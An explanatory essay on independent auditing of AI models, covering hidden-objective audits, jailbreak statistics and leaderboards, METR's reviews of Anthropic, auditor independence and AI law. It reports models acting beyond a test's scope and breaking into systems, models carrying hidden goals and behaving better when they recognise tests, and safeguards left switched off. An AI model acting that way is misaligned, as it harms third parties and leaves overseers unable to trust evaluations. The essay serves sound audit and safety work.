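The access auditors need depends on the claim they are checking. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model through an ordinary interface, failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much the extra access helped, but the result is a reason not to rely on conversation alone.

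Auditors can't detect some faults from an ordinary account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes classifiers that were inactive on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor who attacked Claude as a normal customer would have found the classifiers working. Auditors should therefore ask for a list of every route to the model and check in the logs that the safeguards are running on each one.

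The plan also has to prevent the test from affecting people outside it. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and has since stopped doing so by default.

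The time allowed for an audit can decide its result. *State of Jailbreaks* reports a case in which breaking a model's safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, while breaking those against other harmful content took ten minutes. The biological safeguards would have passed a two-hour audit and failed a six-hour one, so a report that gives only "pass" or "fail" is missing essential information if it doesn't say how long the audit lasted.

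The client should agree in advance to publish, because otherwise it could commission five audits and release only the most flattering.

A new model needs a new audit even if it outperforms the old one in every other respect. In the UK institute's data, scores on general ability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. When a safeguard changes or a new attack appears, rerunning only the relevant part of the audit may be enough. Audits at fixed intervals help catch changes that nobody reported. Checking every three months that Anthropic's classifiers were running on all traffic would have limited the eleven-month gap in coverage to three months at most. A bug bounty can keep some testing going between audits.

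### Reading a clean result

Suppose the auditors make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p = 1\%$ this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

If 300 attempts produce no success, auditors can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The upper limit after $n$ attempts without a success is approximately $3/n$, so 30 attempts give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

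A limit of 1% may not be reassuring. If the true rate were just below it, a criminal who sent 10,000 malicious emails would succeed almost 100 times. One success in 300 attempts, rather than none, would raise the upper limit only to about 1.6%. That is a small change in the limit, though it looks dramatic in a headline. It matters much more if the claim was that the attack could never work, because one success disproves that claim.

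The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the auditors wrote ten attacks and ran each one 30 times, the 300 attempts would test only ten ideas. In the worst case, where all 30 runs of an attack succeed or fail together, the upper limit would be about 26%.

A larger problem is that the limit applies only to attacks like those the auditors tried. Some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had stopped almost every attack in public tests. More attempts of the same kind would not have revealed their weaknesses.

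Grading errors also weaken a clean result. If the grading software misses a quarter of the successful attacks, 300 attempts with no recorded successes give a limit of about 1.3% instead of 1%.

A model may also score well for reasons other than robustness. Maple and colleagues found that three of the eight models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked directly. Those models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests or learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The MLCommons paper notes that a system that does nothing is trivially safe. Auditors should therefore include harmless requests written in the style of an attack and check that the model answers them.

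Comparing two versions takes many more attempts than testing one. Auditors would need about 2,300 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has raised an attack's success rate from 1% to 2%. A company that makes 300 attempts every quarter will catch a sudden, large rise in the success rate but could easily miss a gradual one.

### Whether public audits change products

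The best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies people in photographs as men or women. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Across the three companies' software, error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

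Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, a little over a year after the original measurements, and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (audited) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ (audited) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (audited) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
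| Amazon (not audited before) | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not audited before) | Not measured | 22.5% |

All three audited companies improved greatly, while the other two had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the audited companies in 2017. We would expect this pattern if public criticism had pushed the audited companies to fix their products.

The comparison can't prove it, however. Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't choose the audited companies at random, and those companies may already have been working on better versions. The second audit reused the first audit's photographs, so a company could have improved more on pictures like these than on its customers' pictures. Greater accuracy also doesn't necessarily make a product more beneficial, as with face recognition at protests.

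In a more recent case, from August 2025, FAR.AI found that four leading chatbots would nearly always try to persuade users of conspiracy theories and controversial opinions when asked to. On plainly harmful topics, even the most cautious of the four tried in about a quarter of cases. FAR.AI says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that disclosing this test, along with its attacks on GPT-5, led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. FAR.AI then tested newer models and reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the GPT and Claude models had improved but Gemini had become worse.

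Google's case suggests that a company can fix a problem after an audit and still lose the benefit in a later model. Without the second test, the public would have known only about the fixes. The face-analysis audits and the persuasion tests also had the advantage of naming the companies, because a company has less to gain by improving before the next round if its result is anonymous.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

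FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard applies the same idea to jailbreaks. In the week of July 13, 2026, Timm and colleagues tested whether four companies' main models met the team's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. They began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research and online forums. Software assembled 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced attacker chose another 500.

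Running every combination on all 360 dangerous requests would have been too expensive, so the team used three rounds. In each of five areas of harm, it first tried every combination on eight requests and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. It then tested the rest on 24 different requests and kept those that worked on at least half. In the last round, the remaining combinations had to meet the standard's threshold by working on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the area.

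| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. The dollar figures are less certain, because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and pays only to use the models. An attacker who had to build the software would spend more, but one with the expert's experience might spend less. Timm and colleagues say that other ways of estimating the cost change the amounts but not the ranking.

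Like any clean result, the zeros don't rule out universal jailbreaks. No successes among 1,000 random combinations suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations are universal jailbreaks. But the building blocks can form over 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

The judging software missed about 24% of successes, which makes the zeros even weaker evidence. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. The misses may have been less even, and they could not explain why Grok had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and Fable 5 had none. However, the sample that people checked contained no successful jailbreaks of the Claude or GPT models, so FAR.AI could not measure how often the software would miss one on those models.

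The team also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the universal jailbreaks in this test produce detailed and relevant answers that might not work. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI plans to update the ranking when developers release new models. The July results don't cover successors such as Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a buyer shouldn't assume that a new model ranks where its predecessor did.

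### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. It covers many more models than the leaderboard, with results for 54 on chemical and biological misuse, and includes attacks spread over several messages. Gray Swan collects attacks from public contests, in which people can adapt to a model's replies, and keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

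| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates would be compatible with FAR.AI's zeros for the best models in July even if the models had not changed. FAR.AI looked for one technique that an attacker could reuse on most requests in a field, and a model without that weakness may still fail occasionally. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% success rate would give an attacker about a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. That would be serious if one answer were enough to do harm, but much less so if the attacker needed fifty in a row.

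Gray Swan's contest of November 16 to 27 also shows how much the results of testing depend on who does it. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them, but only 1,179 participants, or 26%, succeeded even once. If a company had hired one of them at random to audit its model, the audit would probably have found no weaknesses.

A buyer can use the leaderboard to rule out models that are vulnerable to low-effort, reusable attacks, and the tracker to compare newer models. Gray Swan also sells AI security products, so its commercial interests are relevant as well as its published independence policy.

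### What METR could verify at Anthropic

A developer's claims about risk are harder to audit because most of the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The nonprofit METR reviewed this argument in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could check whether the company's evidence, if true, supported its conclusion, and read examples that the public version left out. But they could not confirm the evidence by examining the models or the company's records.

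Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave little of the credit to alignment training or safeguards, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The withheld examples made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even this fairly light review therefore gave the public information it could not have got from the published report.

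Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because the public never hears about the reviews that a company blocks.

By then Anthropic had begun to give METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would be treated much like employees. On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the private report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

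The greater access came with greater secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to say that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Readers had been able to follow METR's reasoning in October, when METR couldn't check the facts. In November METR could check far more of them, but readers had to take its word for what they showed.

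Preparing for an outside review can expose faults before the reviewers begin. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three break-ins by its models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

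### Auditors who depend on their clients

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

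METR's record answers part of this criticism. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim (METR, 2026). An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published this. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors can rely on the law if a bank shuts them out, while METR can only complain.

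FAR.AI is in a similar position, since it helped OpenAI test and improve the safeguards of GPT-5 and later ranked GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two most secure models. The ranking may well be accurate, because the work was meant to improve the safeguards. However, a company that has worked with an auditor has had a chance to fix the kinds of weakness that auditor looks for, so a buyer would learn more if a second auditor with different methods agreed.

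An experiment on pollution audits shows that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and told them that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the improvement can't be credited to payment alone. But AI developers could adopt all of them by paying into a common fund that gives auditors a fixed fee, and letting someone else choose the auditors and recheck some of their work.

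The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It covers evaluators' working conditions, such as their independence and access, and doesn't grade the models they test. Requirement 5.4, for example, obliges evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find, as Transluce explains in its own policy. A client therefore knows before the audit starts how the auditor will disclose any vulnerabilities.

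A standard like this cannot remove every conflict. For example, when Transluce signs a confidentiality agreement to get privileged access, it promises only to try to follow the spirit of its policy. Someone who reads that an audit met AEF-1 should still look for the disclosure policy, its exceptions, and any statement about what the client removed.

### Models that recognise tests

An audit can also mislead because the model behaves better when it detects a test. One limitation listed in Anthropic's August report is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of records from tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test record as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human volunteers.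 Newer models may well be better at this.

Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 300 trials, only about 30 of them are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper limit on its failure rate there is about 10%, not 1%. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

The problem of models behaving differently in tests is most serious for audits of what a model chooses to do, such as whether an agent cheats or conceals mistakes. It matters less for a separate classifier that blocks dangerous answers, which normally behaves the same way in a test as in use. Auditors can make tests more realistic by basing them on real tasks, with private details removed. They can also look for signs in the model's reasoning that it suspects a test, and report results separately for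 trials with and without those signs. A model may leave its suspicions out of its written reasoning, though, so this is only a partial check.

### Audits that reassure without finding faults

A client can judge an audit that found no weaknesses by testing whether the auditors would have noticed any. The client plants several known weaknesses in a test copy of the model without telling the auditors where they are. If the auditors find only two out of ten, their failure to find any in the real model offers little reassurance. The planted weaknesses need to resemble the ones people fear, since auditors who find easy weaknesses may still miss hard ones.

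Anthropic's search of 481 million records found all four incidents that were already known. This is an encouraging check, but a search that typically caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The staff who designed the search also knew what those four incidents looked like.

The most worrying empty audits check documents but never test the product. A developer can have an excellent written policy on classifiers while the classifiers are switched off for some users. Auditors should say which claims they tested, which they accepted from the client, and which they could not examine. The client's advertisements should state the same limits.

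### What the law requires

In the EU and two US states, some of this work is no longer entirely voluntary. The main rules for developers of the most powerful models are as follows.

| Law | Adversarial testing | Outside review | Dates | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers must carry it out and document it | Not compulsory under the Act itself | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
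| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and summarise the results | They must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely follows California's approach | Largely follows California's approach | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

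Models that were on sale in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, which goes further than the Act on outside review. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or no suitable evaluator is available. They also agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The exception for missing evaluators is understandable in a young field, but a regulator should check how hard the company tried to find one.

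The EU's fines are much larger than California's. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while a $1 million fine in California would equal about half an hour of that developer's turnover.

Another weakness of California's law is that it relies heavily on what developers promise in their own safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Seven policies scored zero for internal audit, and many used phrases such as "may consider" about important decisions. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than its policy says. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and it would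 be hard to fine a company for not having an audit it had only promised to consider.
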